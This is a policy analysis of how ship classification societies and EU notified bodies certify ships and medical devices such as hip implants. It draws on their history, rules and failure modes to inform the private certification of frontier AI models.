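# What ship classification societies and EU notified bodies teach about private certification of AI

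## Private certification on behalf of the state

Ship classification societies and EU notified bodies are private organisations that certify, with government authority, that ships and products are safe. A classification society writes technical rules for ships, surveys ships against those rules and issues certificates. A ship's flag state, the country that registers it, often also authorises a society to issue the certificates that international law requires. Notified bodies examine products such as hip implants, which a manufacturer cannot sell in the European Union until a notified body confirms that they meet the legal requirements. In both systems, the company being examined usually chooses its certifier and pays the fees.

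Governments sometimes let private firms decide whether something dangerous is safe enough. Understanding what makes this work or fail has become urgent because lawmakers, especially in the United States, are adapting the idea to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Evaluating one means testing what it can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it would help someone build a weapon, and judging from the results how dangerous it is. The certification of ships and medical devices is a good place to look for lessons, since both systems have run long enough to have failures on record and reforms that followed.

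### Certification and its neighbours

Much confusion comes from treating inspection, audit, certification and declaration as interchangeable. *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, sets out the common vocabulary. It defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. Inspection means examining the thing itself, against detailed requirements or, where the inspector uses professional judgement, against general ones. An audit, often of how a company organises its work, means gathering information and evaluating it objectively to see how far the requirements are fulfilled. Neither an inspection nor an audit has to end in a certificate. Certification means that an independent body states that the requirements are fulfilled. If the manufacturer makes that statement about its own product, it is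 called a "declaration".

Accreditation and designation apply to the certifier, not to the ship or implant it certifies. Accreditation is an independent attestation that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in particular tasks. Designation is a government's authorisation for a certifier to carry out specified assessments, according to the definition that PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, reproduces from the 2004 edition of the same standard. An accredited body can still lack the power to issue a certificate that the law recognises.

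| | A cargo ship | A hip implant |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | A surveyor examines the hull and machinery | A laboratory examines samples of the implant |
| Audit | An auditor checks how the shipping company manages safety | The notified body checks how the manufacturer designs and makes its implants |
| Certification | The classification society issues its own class certificate and, for the flag state, the legally required ones | The notified body issues a certificate; the manufacturer then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, the sign of compliance with EU law |
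| Accreditation | The nearest equivalent is outside certification of the society's own quality management system | A national accreditation body may attest to the notified body's competence |
| Designation | The flag state authorises the society, which becomes a "recognised organisation" | A national designating authority appoints the body and notifies it to the European Commission |

A ship carries a class certificate, which can be voluntary, and a statutory certificate, which is compulsory. Under the European Union's *Directive 2009/15/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), a class certificate attests that a ship is fit for a particular use under the classification society's own published rules. A flag state, or a society acting on its behalf, issues a statutory certificate under the international conventions on safety and pollution. The legal scholar Jan De Bruyne, in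 *Tort Law and the Regulation of Classification Societies* (2019), calls class certification the societies' private function and statutory certification their public one.

This distinction is less clear in practice, because the same directive requires member states to ensure that ships under their flags follow a recognised organisation's rules for hull, machinery and electrical installations, unless the state has equivalent rules of its own. Where a state has no such rules, following a private organisation's rules is a condition of sailing under its flag.

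### Who chooses, who pays and who can sue

Private certification on behalf of the state involves four parties. The certified firm, a shipowner or a device manufacturer, chooses the certifier, signs a contract with it and pays it. The certifier carries out the examination and decides whether to issue a certificate. The supervising state authorises the certifier, monitors it and can withdraw the authorisation. The people at risk (crews, passengers, coastal residents and patients) have no say in the choice of certifier, no contract with it and usually no means of judging its work.

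A certifier can count as independent even if its clients pay it, because ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from the control or authority of another. The *Code for Recognized Organizations (RO Code)* (2013) of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, is stricter. A society may not design, build, own or maintain the item it certifies, and it may not depend substantially on a single commercial enterprise for its revenue. The revenue rule limits the influence of any one large customer but does not address a society's interest in keeping its customers in general.

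Some of those who rely on ship certificates have money at stake. De Bruyne lists insurers, cargo owners, charterers and ship buyers, who all use the class certificate to judge a vessel without inspecting it themselves. An insurer that has paid out on several wrecks has reason to distrust the society that classed them, and can act on that distrust when it next quotes a premium. A patient with a faulty implant has no comparable opportunity to act on distrust of the body that certified it.

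The right to sue a classification society belongs mostly to those who have a contract with it. A shipowner can sue under its contract with the society. The European Union directive requires a member state that delegates work to a society to have a written agreement, or an equivalent legal arrangement, that entitles the state to compensation if a court or arbitrator makes it pay for an accident the society caused. The directive provides for no cap on this compensation if the society acted wilfully or with gross negligence. For lesser negligence, the state may cap the compensation, but at no less than €4 million for death and injury and €2 million for property damage.

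People at risk have the weakest position. De Bruyne notes that the directive does not cover the society's civil liability to third parties in its private role. They therefore depend on national tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and courts have often rejected such claims. The certificate alone does not help them much either. ISO/IEC note in their definition of attestation that the assurance it conveys does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees.

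### From an insurers' register to the flag states

The first organised ship certifiers worked mainly for the people who stood to lose money when a ship sank. In 1760, customers of Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London formed the Society for the Registry of Shipping. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Our history* describes them as underwriters (the insurers of ships and cargo), brokers, shipowners and merchants. They published their first register in 1764. Before then, according to the University of Oxford's *The “A1” Reputation of the Lloyd's Register of Shipping* (2019), an underwriter setting a premium had to inspect the ship or trust second-hand information. The register gave each ship's hull a letter (A, E, I, O or U) and its equipment a number from 1 to 4, so "A1" marked the best ships.

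According to Lloyd's Register, the society's present-day successor, subscriptions to the book paid for the surveyors, and shipbuilders paid nothing to appear in it. The users of the grades therefore paid for them, whereas today the shipowners do. Reformers who dislike payment by the client might expect the earlier arrangement to have worked better.

Underwriters held almost all the seats on the society's committee of eleven, and subscribers faced penalties for showing its register to outsiders. In 1797 the committee decided that London-built ships could stay in the first class for thirteen years, while an identical ship from another British port could stay for eight. Angry shipowners founded a rival register two years later. Both registers lost money and standing, and by 1833 the underwriters' register had 163 subscribers and the shipowners' had 75. The two sides merged in 1834 under a committee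 of eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners, and subscriptions rose to 721.

The University of Oxford study concludes that competition had made the grades less accurate. Its evidence is mostly about finances and complaints from the time, and it doesn't count ships lost, so a safer conclusion is that the quarrel destroyed confidence in both books. The merged society did, however, take steps to protect its surveyors' independence. It paid port surveyors £150 to £200 a year, when skilled city workers earned about £50, barred them from investing in ships they inspected, and moved them often between ports to keep them from growing too close to local builders.

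A comprehensive rulebook for building wooden ships also came only after the merger, so surveyors at Lloyd's graded ships for some seventy years before they had full building rules to grade them against. This complicates a finding by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government unit that interviewed experts on certification in fields from aerospace to medical devices. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) found that certification is consistently one of the last parts of a governance system to mature, after standards and methods of assessment. But critics in those seventy years complained that Lloyd's standards varied from port to port, which gives some support to CDEI's view that certification works poorly until the standards exist.

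The British state began to rely on the work of Lloyd's Register in the second half of the nineteenth century. In 1864 Parliament made the testing of ships' cables compulsory, to specifications the society had already set. Less scrupulous testing houses soon opened, and in 1871 the Board of Trade, the responsible ministry, asked the society to do all the testing. In 1890 Parliament adopted the society's limit on how deeply a loaded ship may sit in the water as the legal load line, and the government authorised three bodies, including the society, to survey ships for it. Many other countries came to exempt ships classed by the society from government inspection.

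In 1878, the owners of a steamer sued the society for suspending their ship's classification. They lost, and the judge held that "the chief duty of the Association is not to shipowners, but to the public".

Virtually all flag administrations find it necessary to delegate some or all of their survey and certification work, according to training material from TRACECA, a transport programme linking Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia. An IMO code that took effect in 2015 brings together the requirements a classification society must meet before a flag state may delegate statutory work to it.

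### The European route

The EU system began as trade policy. To let goods cross borders freely, the European Community spent years writing detailed technical requirements into legislation. Until 1986 this needed the agreement of every member state, and progress was slow. Under the Council of the European Communities' *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985), legislation would set only the essential safety requirements, and standards organisations would work out the technical detail. The standards would stay voluntary, but national authorities would have to presume that a product made to those standards met the law. A manufacturer could ignore the standards, but it would then have to prove that its product was safe enough, with an attestation from an independent body.

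Ministers accepted the manufacturer's own declaration as one form of proof, and they cautioned against reading the scheme as a general demand for third-party certification. They also insisted that public authorities keep their responsibility for safety. A member state could pull a dangerous product from sale despite its certificate, and was then to take measures against whoever had issued the certificate.

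In 2008 the European Union overhauled the system. Decision 768/2008 set out model provisions for later product laws, including conformity assessment procedures and requirements for the bodies that carry them out. A companion regulation covered accreditation and market surveillance (authorities' checks on products already on sale).

Because of their different histories, the two systems divide rule-writing and checking differently. A classification society checks ships against rules it writes itself, whereas a notified body checks products against legal requirements and standards that others have written. The notified body's staff may well sit on the committees that write the standards, however.

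### What states gain and what they give up

The first reason De Bruyne gives for delegation is that classification societies know more than flag states about inspecting and certifying ships. The second is cost. Without the societies, flag states would have to employ their own surveyors at public expense, whereas under delegation the shipowner pays.

Geographic reach matters more in certifying ships than in certifying most things, because a ship may need a survey in a port thousands of miles from the country that registered it. Few governments could keep staff in all those ports. Lloyd's Register already had 66 surveyors outside the United Kingdom in 1884.

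For products, speed was a large part of the appeal. The British minister Paul Channon told the House of Commons that the new arrangements would simplify and speed up the setting of standards (UK Parliament, *HC Deb 22 May 1985 vol 79 c450W*, 1985). Under the 1985 scheme, a standards organisation could revise the technical detail without a new directive, which was needed only to change an essential requirement.

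The state loses first-hand knowledge when it delegates inspections, because the people who inspect the tanks and read the test reports work for someone else. Officials who no longer do this work may in time find it hard to judge. The directive on ship inspection is meant to limit this problem. A society must report changes, suspensions and withdrawals of class to the state it works for, the agreement between them must allow for random and detailed inspections of ships, and the state must monitor each society at least every two years.

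In principle, EU member states may not refuse to authorise a society that holds EU recognition, although they may limit the number they use, provided their grounds are transparent and objective. A flag state that delegates certification remains responsible under the international conventions for the ships it registers.

### Four ways it can go wrong

Four problems recur in both systems and are easily confused: certifier shopping, capture, competence and liability. A tanker with badly corroded ballast tanks shows how they differ. In certifier shopping, the owner responds to a demand for new steel by moving the ship to a society that will require less. Capture is slower and harder to see. The society, the people who write its rules or the officials who supervise it come to serve the industry instead of the public, and the rules begin to allow more corrosion. Competence concerns whether the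 surveyor has the training, equipment and time to find the corrosion. Liability concerns who pays if the tanker breaks up while holding a valid certificate, and whether the prospect of paying makes societies more careful beforehand.

One shipwreck can involve all four, but fixing one may not help with another, or may make it worse. A society that trains its surveyors better will find more corrosion, which gives an owner who wants to avoid repairs more reason to leave the society.

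## How a ship is classed and certified

Anyone who orders a new oil tanker needs a classification society before the shipyard cuts any steel. More than 50 organisations offer some form of ship classification, according to *Classification societies* (2022), by the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). IACS members class over 90% of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage, so the tanker will probably be classed by one of them, such as Lloyd's Register, DNV or the American Bureau of Shipping.

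### From the drawings to the sea trials

The society's engineers start by comparing the ship's plans with its published rules, which cover hull strength and the reliability of propulsion, steering and power generation. They do not design the ship. IACS insists that class rules cannot serve as a design code, and many choices, such as the type and power of the engine or the crew size, generally fall outside them.

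Surveyors then visit the factories that make the steel, engine, generators and castings, and check these products against the rules. Some components arrive with a certificate from a different society. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009) requires EU-recognised societies to agree, in appropriate cases, on when to accept each other's certificates for materials and equipment. Marine insurers are wary of this because a society that accepts a rival's certificate relies on work it has not seen. *EU Recognised Organisations and Mutual Recognition* (2025), a position paper from the International Union of Marine Insurance (IUMI), recommends limiting the practice to parts proven to have little importance for safety.

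In the shipyard, a surveyor checks that the builders follow the approved plans. A surveyor also attends the sea trials, when the yard runs the finished ship at sea to test its machinery and equipment. If everything conforms, the society assigns class and issues a certificate that normally runs for five years.

The shipyard usually signs the classification contract for a new ship and pays the fee, which it recovers in the ship's price. Component makers usually pay for the certificates on what they sell. During construction, the society's client is therefore often the company whose work it checks. After delivery, the owner becomes the client and pays for the surveys.

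IACS describes a class certificate as an attestation that the ship complies with the classification society's rules, and expressly not as a warranty of safety or seaworthiness. IACS has an obvious interest in this reading, since its members want to avoid liability for shipwrecks. But its reason is fair, because a society has no control over how the owner crews, operates and maintains the ship between surveys.

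### The five-year cycle

To keep its class, the tanker must pass a fixed programme of surveys. Suppose its certificate has an anniversary date of 15 April.

| Survey | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | Each year, between 16 January and 15 July | A general examination of the hull, equipment and machinery, with some tests; it takes from several hours to a few days |
| Intermediate | Once, between three months before the second anniversary and three months after the third | A closer examination; depending on the ship's age and type, it may include dry-docking and measurements of the steel's thickness |
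| Renewal | By the fifth anniversary | An extensive examination, in most cases partly out of the water, with thickness measurements; it can take several weeks |
| Bottom | Twice in five years, at most 36 months apart | An examination of the outside of the hull, in dry dock or afloat |
| Boiler | Twice in five years | An examination of the drained boilers, inside and out |

The surveys become more rigorous as the ship ages. From the age of 15, for example, a tanker must go into dry dock for the bottom survey between two renewal surveys. In exceptional cases the society may let the owner postpone a renewal survey by up to three months, but the next five-year period still starts from the original due date.

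Even a renewal survey does not cover everything. The surveyor looks over the items listed in the rules, checks a sample of parts in detail and watches tests. IACS notes that a surveyor may go on board only once in twelve months and cannot scrutinise the entire structure on that visit. Guidelines therefore direct the surveyor to places where experience suggests corrosion, high stress or fatigue. Some of the evidence comes from firms that work for the owner, such as those that measure the steel with ultrasound. The IMO requires the flag state or the society to approve and control any such firm if its results affect a decision on a statutory certificate.

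Tests can also mislead. In 2025 IACS ran a year-long inspection campaign on ships' emergency power. According to Infomarine, the campaign was a response to port state control officers, who inspect visiting foreign ships for the port's country, questioning the reliability of "simulated blackout" tests. Sea News' *Maritime safety report released* (2026) states that the campaign covered 36,723 ships and found deficiencies on 853, or 2.32%. The most common faults were in quick-closing valves, followed by control units and electrical circuits. The rate is low, but it is not an independent measure of how well the societies test, because their own association ran the campaign.

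Between surveys, the society depends on the owner's honesty. The owner must promptly report any damage or defect that may affect class. If the owner doesn't report a cracked frame, it may go undetected until the next survey, or longer if the surveyor samples a different part of the hull.

### Conditions, suspension and withdrawal

Suppose an annual survey finds corrosion in the tanker's ballast tanks. If the steel has wasted beyond the allowable limits over a large area, and this weakens the hull or threatens its watertightness, the owner must repair it promptly and thoroughly. If the surveyor considers the damage acceptable for a limited period, the society issues a "condition of class", which requires a specific repair or survey by a set date, and the ship can keep trading in the meantime. The owner pays for the steel, the time in the repair yard and the surveyor's return visit, so a strict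 survey can be very expensive.

Missing one of the main surveys suspends class automatically. In the example above, this happens if the annual survey is incomplete at the end of 15 July. In other cases the society has to decide whether to suspend class, for instance when the owner lets a condition of class run past its deadline, carries out major repairs without calling a surveyor or overloads the ship. IACS acknowledges that until a society knows about a breach and has decided what to do about it, the society generally cannot confirm whether the ship is still in class.

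If a suspension lasts more than six months, the society withdraws class. It also withdraws class at the owner's request, so an owner can leave for another society. Rules on transfers are meant to stop owners from escaping repairs this way. The society must inform the owner and the flag state of a suspension or withdrawal, tell insurers who ask, and publish it on its website. The European Parliament and Council require EU-recognised societies to enter the change within 72 hours in the database that port state control officers use.

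### Two certificates from one survey

A ship that loses its class generally loses its statutory certificates for construction and equipment too, because the flag state invalidates them. The society's private work of certifying class and its public work of issuing statutory certificates are separate in law but closely connected in practice. Statutory certificates are based on international conventions, the best known of which is SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. Others cover pollution and how deeply a ship may be loaded.

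Lifeboats and other life-saving appliances generally fall outside the class rules, but the tanker needs a statutory certificate for them. The hull is subject to both class and statutory requirements. Like the EU directive, SOLAS requires the hull to meet the rules of a recognised society or equivalent national standards. A flag state can therefore accept the society's class survey of the hull as its own statutory survey. Many flag states have moved most statutory surveys to a five-year cycle so that the society can carry out class and statutory surveys on the same visit. The owner contracts with the society for both certificates and normally pays for both.

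IACS members generally do not do statutory work for ships they don't class. The main exceptions are certificates for safety management and security, which a shipping company may want from a single certifier for its whole fleet. In practice, an owner who chooses a classification society from those the flag state has authorised is also choosing who inspects the ship for that state.

### How a flag state delegates

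The IMO's Code for Recognized Organizations governs this delegation. Its first two parts are binding. A flag state must specify what the society may do on its behalf and may not authorise work beyond the society's capabilities. It must give the society specific instructions, including what to do if a ship is unfit to sail, and tell the IMO which societies it has authorised and what powers they have.

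The society must use surveyors employed only by it, except for radio surveys, which it may subcontract. Each surveyor needs at least two years of higher education in a relevant technical field, or a nautical qualification and experience as a ship's officer. The society must audit each of its offices at least once every three years. Every year it must also examine individual jobs in detail, including by watching a surveyor or plan reviewer at work. An accredited outside body must certify its quality management system.

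The code's third part, on how a flag state should supervise its societies, is only guidance. It advises the state to carry out extra surveys of its own, employ people who know the rules well, and look at how often port state control detains the ships that a society has certified. It also allows the state to rely on audits by an accredited certification body. A flag state with few technical staff is therefore largely free to leave the checking to others.

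### Recognition by the European Union

EU member states may authorise only societies that the European Commission has recognised. There are 11, according to the European Maritime Safety Agency's page *Classification societies*. A member state that wants to use another society must ask the Commission to recognise it, and the Commission and the member state then assess the society together.

The regulation requires a society to have extensive experience, comprehensive published rules, enough staff for the size of the fleet it classes, and surveyors who can cover the whole world. Shipowners and shipbuilders may not control it. Neither the society nor its surveyors may work on a ship if they have business, personal or family links to the owner or operator. The Commission can limit recognition to certain types or sizes of ship.

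The Commission must reassess each society at least every two years, together with the state that first proposed it. For these reassessments, EMSA inspects head offices, some regional and site offices, and ships. In 2025 its inspectors focused on how societies applied class and statutory requirements and on whether their internal controls worked, according to EMSA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026). The inspectors can also examine ships under non-EU flags, because a society must make every certificate conditional on the owner not opposing their access. EMSA is a public agency, so its inspectors do not depend on fees from the societies they inspect.

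If a society falls short, the Commission first orders it to correct the problem. It can also fine the society for serious or repeated failures, or for deliberately misleading the inspectors, and add periodic penalties until the society complies. The fines and penalties together may not exceed 5% of the society's average annual turnover from the regulated work over the previous three years. The Commission must withdraw recognition if repeated and serious failures pose an unacceptable threat to safety or the environment, or if the society fails to pay its fines or tries to insure itself against them.

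Withdrawal would hurt shipowners as well as the society. Owners who also use the society for class would have to move their ships to a non-EU flag or risk breaking their contracts with it. This gives the Commission a reason to try corrective orders and fines first.

### IACS and its common rules

The largest societies also regulate one another. In 1930 an international convention on load lines recommended that societies work together to make their standards of strength as uniform as possible. Seven societies founded the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) in 1968. Its governing council has one senior manager from each member, and specialist working groups draft its technical rules.

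Most of these rules are "Unified Requirements", minimum standards that each member incorporates into its own rules and may exceed. A member can register a reservation against part of one if it gives technical reasons. IACS also adopted Common Structural Rules, which allow no reservations, for the hulls of double-hull oil tankers and bulk carriers contracted since April 2006. The tanker's hull must therefore meet the same minimum rules whichever IACS member its owner chooses. This limits how far members can compete by writing weaker rules, though their surveyors may still differ in how strictly they apply them.

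IACS also has some influence over public rules. Where a convention is unclear or leaves a point to the flag state's satisfaction, IACS can adopt a common interpretation, which its members must apply unless the flag state has given definite instructions of its own. IACS resolutions on the safe use of new fuels also underpin IMO regulations, according to Marine Link's *IACS 2025 Annual Review Highlights Safety Role of Class* (2026). Smaller societies therefore have a stake in access to IACS, which became the subject of an EU competition case.

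A society must comply with the IACS quality scheme to be a member. IACS adopted the scheme in 1991 and issued the first certificates two years later. The requirements draw on international standards for quality management and inspection, and now also on the IMO code. Accredited outside bodies carry out the audits, and the procedures in IACS (2022) provide for IACS staff to observe them. EU law separately required the recognised societies to set up an independent body to assess and certify their quality systems, and the Commission periodically assesses that body. Much of this checking concerns whether a society follows its procedures, which is easier to establish than whether its ships are safe.

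A society that stops complying with the scheme no longer qualifies for membership. In the best-known removal, IACS withdrew the membership of the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping in March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Because that removal had a different background, it is weak evidence of how IACS would treat a member whose surveys were poor.

### Insurers, lenders and oil companies

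Owners also have commercial reasons to keep their ships in class. Hull insurers commonly make class a condition of cover. Banks that take a ship as security for a loan commonly require the owner to keep it in class, and charterers ask for class before they hire a ship. An owner whose ship loses class may therefore lose insurance, breach a loan agreement and lose a charter before any government has acted.

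These demands give an owner a strong reason to hold a class certificate from a reputable society, but a weaker reason to want a strict surveyor, because an insurer or bank that only asks whether the ship is in class will not notice how strict the surveyor was.

Oil companies look more closely at ships through a system they set up called "vetting", in which a charterer decides whether a particular ship suits a particular cargo or voyage. Charterers in other trades later copied it. IACS's *The Respective Roles of Classification Societies and Vetting Agencies* describes the work as largely desk-based. Vetting staff combine class records with the ship's safety history and reports from third-party inspection schemes, such as SIRE for oil tankers and CDI for chemical tankers. They may repeat the assessment before every charter. The ship's operator often pays for the inspection, but the charterer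 makes the vetting decision and will suffer if the ship turns out to be bad.

IACS argues that vetting cannot replace class. Vetting agencies follow their own criteria, and no outside authority sets minimum qualifications for their inspectors, whereas class surveyors must meet the IMO code's requirements. IACS is defending its members' business here, but the two checks do differ in scope. Vetting covers the crew's performance and how the operator runs the ship, which class largely leaves out. The existence of vetting therefore suggests that oil companies find class certificates insufficient on their own, but it doesn't prove that they distrust them. Vetting staff also treat a ship's conditions of class as a possible warning sign, so an owner may lose business over a condition as well as having to pay for the repair.

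## How a notified body is appointed and certifies a product

A company that wants to certify hip implants for the European market applies to the government of the member state where it is established. If that government appoints it, the company can certify implants for sale in every member state. The European Parliament and Council set out a model procedure for such appointments in *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) and a more elaborate one for medical devices in *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation (MDR).

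### Appointment by one member state

The company applies to the state's designating authority and lists the types of device it wants to certify. Under the general model, accreditation is the preferred proof of competence. Under the MDR, an accreditation certificate counts only towards the organisational and quality management requirements, and the authority must assess the rest itself. The authority's officials work with experts from the Commission and other member states to study the company's documents and inspect its offices. The company must correct any shortcomings they find. The officials who decide on the appointment must not be the ones who carried out the assessment.

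Much of the assessment concerns independence. A notified body and its assessors must not design, make, supply or maintain the devices they assess, or sell the manufacturer advice about them. An assessor who has worked for or advised a manufacturer must not assess its products for three years afterwards. The pay of managers and assessors must not depend on the results of their assessments. The general model also bans linking pay to the number of assessments. The MDR omits this ban, but requires staff to be free from financial inducements that might influence their judgement.

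The staff who review product files need a relevant degree and four years' professional experience, including two years with the device or technology they review or the science behind it. Factory auditors also need four years' experience, including two in quality management. The body may use outside experts for parts of the work, but its own employees must make the final decision on each certificate. It must also carry liability insurance that matches the risks of the devices it certifies, unless the state assumes the liability. The MDR sets no minimum sum.

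Once the authority has decided to appoint the company, the member state notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have 28 days to object. If nobody objects, the Commission gives the body an identification number and lists it in NANDO, a public database that shows which devices each notified body may assess. The appointment takes effect the day after the body is listed. If someone objects, the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities chaired by the Commission, gives an opinion. The appointing state must answer an unfavourable opinion in writing, but it can stand by its decision. The Commission must then publish the appointment, so other governments can delay an appointment but cannot veto it.

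They have good reason to care, because a manufacturer may choose any notified body listed for its type of device, in any member state, and a device that complies with the law and carries the CE mark can move freely throughout the EU. A patient in Portugal may receive an implant certified by a body that Portuguese officials neither appointed nor supervise. By December 2025 there were 51 notified bodies for medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would simplify the MDR.

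After appointing a body, the designating authority must inspect it on site at least once a year, watch its auditors at work in a manufacturer's factory and review a sample of its product files. Every few years the authority repeats the full assessment. If the body falls short, the authority can restrict the range of devices it may certify, suspend it for up to a year (renewable once) or withdraw its status. The authority then has three months to report on how this affects the certificates the body has issued, and it must order the body to suspend or withdraw any it should not have issued.

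### From self-declaration to full review

Many products carry the CE mark without any notified body having examined them. The 2008 decision lets lawmakers choose from assessment procedures, called "modules", which range from the manufacturer's own checks to close outside scrutiny. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) count eight modules, labelled A to H, some with variants.

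Under module A, the manufacturer checks its own design and production, compiles a technical file and signs a declaration. Some variants add product checks, which the manufacturer's own accredited department may carry out if it takes no part in design or production. Under module B, a notified body examines the design or a specimen of the product, and a second module then covers production. Under module F, the notified body checks finished products, either every one or a statistical sample. Module G, in which the body examines a single product, comes closest to the survey of a new ship. Under module H, the body approves and monitors the manufacturer's whole quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking products.

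Lawmakers writing a product law are supposed to choose modules that match the risk, without imposing more burden than it justifies. Where they require third-party assessment, they should consider letting the manufacturer choose between an audit of its quality system and an examination of its products.

The MDR applies the same principle but uses its own procedures instead of the standard modules. It divides devices into four classes by their intended purpose and risks.

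| Class | Example | What a notified body checks before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | Wheelchair | Nothing; the manufacturer declares conformity itself. For sterile devices, measuring devices and reusable surgical instruments, the body checks only those aspects |
| IIa | Dental filling | The quality management system, and the technical file of at least one device in each category |
| IIb | Condom | The quality management system, and the technical file of at least one device in each generic group; for most implants, the file of every device |
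| III (high risk) | Artificial hip, breast implant | The quality management system, and the technical file of every device |

For classes IIa and above, manufacturers can also choose procedures based more on examining products. For some class IIb implants, such as sutures and staples, the notified body does not have to review the file for every device. The Commission amended the list of these exemptions in March 2026, according to Europalov's *Delegert kommisjonsforordning (EU) 2026/1359* (2026).

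A device's class depends on the harm it could cause. Software that informs a diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa, but it is in class III if the resulting decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. If a manufacturer and its notified body disagree about a device's class, a national authority decides. This safeguard applies only once a notified body is involved, so a product that its manufacturer wrongly puts in class I may reach the market before anyone outside the company has checked the classification.

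### Harmonised standards

As under the 1985 scheme, a product made to the right standards is presumed to meet the law. These must now be "harmonised" standards, which a European standards organisation has adopted at the Commission's request, and the Commission must have published a reference to them in the EU's *Official Journal*. The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. For instance, the MDR requires an implant's materials to be compatible with the body, and separate standards describe how to test for this.

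The presumption also binds notified bodies. If a manufacturer's quality system meets the relevant harmonised standard, the notified body must assume that it meets the law, unless it can justify a different conclusion. This makes assessments more predictable and saves manufacturers from arguing each point from first principles. But a weak standard can weaken every certificate that relies on it. A member state or the Commission can object to a standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its reference.

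Standards also have to keep up with the law and technology. In June 2026, five years after the MDR took effect, the Commission added or updated references to standards, including those on the biological evaluation of devices and on non-active surgical implants, according to *Updated EU harmonised standards under MDR* by the certification company DQS. Where standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications".

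### Certifying an artificial hip

A manufacturer with a new artificial hip first looks for a notified body whose appointment covers joint implants. Notified bodies must publish their standard fees, so the manufacturer can compare prices. It may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose any earlier application that another body refused or that it withdrew before a decision. Its contract with the notified body requires it to report serious incidents involving its devices to the body, and allows the body to suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate.

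The body then audits the manufacturer's quality management system. At least one member of the audit team should have experience assessing the relevant technology. The auditors visit the manufacturer's factory and, where appropriate, its suppliers. They examine how the company controls design changes, checks the materials it buys, deals with defects and follows up on complaints after sale. If the system passes, the body issues a certificate for it.

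Because the hip implant is in class III, the notified body must also review its technical file. Specialists assess the design, the risk analysis, the sterilisation method and the evidence that the materials are safe to implant. They also assess the clinical evaluation, which is the manufacturer's evidence that the device works in patients and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Because the manufacturer has collected and interpreted this evidence, the notified body needs staff who can challenge it scientifically. If the file doesn't answer a question, the notified body can carry out laboratory tests or tell the manufacturer to do so.

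Before certifying a class III implant, the notified body normally also sends its assessment of the clinical evaluation to an expert panel, for which the European Medicines Agency provides the secretariat. The panel's opinion is advisory, so a notified body that disagrees can still issue the certificate, but it must give the authorities a full justification. The Commission reports such cases to the European Parliament and the Council each year. The notified body can skip the panel if the hip is a modified version of one the manufacturer already sells for the same purpose and the changes do not worsen the balance of benefits and risks. The notified body judges whether the manufacturer has shown this, so it has some control over whether the outside experts see the case.

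Until now, notified bodies have varied widely in how long they take to certify a product and how they quote for the work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) sets maximum times for contracts signed from 25 February 2027. A notified body will have 30 days to review the application and sign the contract, 120 days for the audit, 90 days for the product file and 20 days to decide and issue the certificates. Since the audit and file review normally run in parallel, the total is 170 days. The calendar time may be much longer, because the clock stops during the expert panel's work and while the manufacturer answers questions, up to four times in the audit and four times in the file review. A notified body may not refuse a certificate just because time has run out. It will also have to give an itemised estimate of its costs and warn the manufacturer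 before exceeding it by more than 10%.

The hip's certificate lasts at most five years. The notified body can limit it to certain groups of patients or require further clinical studies after the hip goes on sale. The manufacturer then signs a declaration, on its own responsibility, that the hip complies with the law, and applies the CE mark.

### Surveillance after the certificate

The notified body returns at least once every 12 months to check that the manufacturer still follows its approved procedures. It must also make an unannounced audit at least once every five years. During that audit, it tests a sample of finished devices or takes samples from the production line, or it may buy or collect devices from the market instead. For class III devices, it also tests essential parts or materials. Where appropriate, the auditors compare the quantity of material the manufacturer has bought or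 produced with the number of devices it has made. This comparison could expose a fraud like the one at the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with silicone it had not declared.

A manufacturer that plans a substantial change to its quality system must tell the notified body, which decides whether a new audit is necessary. Changes to the approved hip implant may also need the notified body's approval. If the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements and does not correct the problem in time, the body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate.

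Renewal will become lighter for certificates that expire on or after 25 November 2027. Under the European Commission's new rules, the notified body must concentrate on changes to the device, the latest clinical evidence and reports of safety problems, and is not supposed to repeat its first assessment. The argument for the change is that some bodies have made manufacturers repeat almost the whole procedure, at great expense. But a lighter renewal also gives the body less chance to notice something it missed the first time. The Commission's 2025 proposal would go further by replacing the five-year limit with periodic reviews.

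The notified body never examines most of the hip implants a factory ships. It relies on the design being sound, the factory following its procedures and the samples representing the rest. It also does not normally run the clinical studies. If a certified hip turns out to be dangerous, the body can withdraw the certificate, but national authorities can order the product off the market.

### How the two systems compare

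| | Classification society | Notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Each flag state authorises the societies it uses; EU states must choose from those the Commission recognises | One member state appoints the body; the others can object |
| Rule-writer | The society writes its own class rules; international conventions govern statutory certificates | EU law sets the requirements; standards organisations supply much of the detail |
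| Payer | The shipyard during construction, then the shipowner | The manufacturer |
| Renewal | Usually every five years, with annual surveys | At most every five years for devices, with annual audits |
| Reach | Worldwide, but statutory work only for flag states that have authorised the society | The whole EU market, but only for the listed types of product |

An EU member state cannot refuse a notified body that another state has appointed, even if it distrusts that body, whereas any flag state outside the EU can decline to use a classification society it distrusts.

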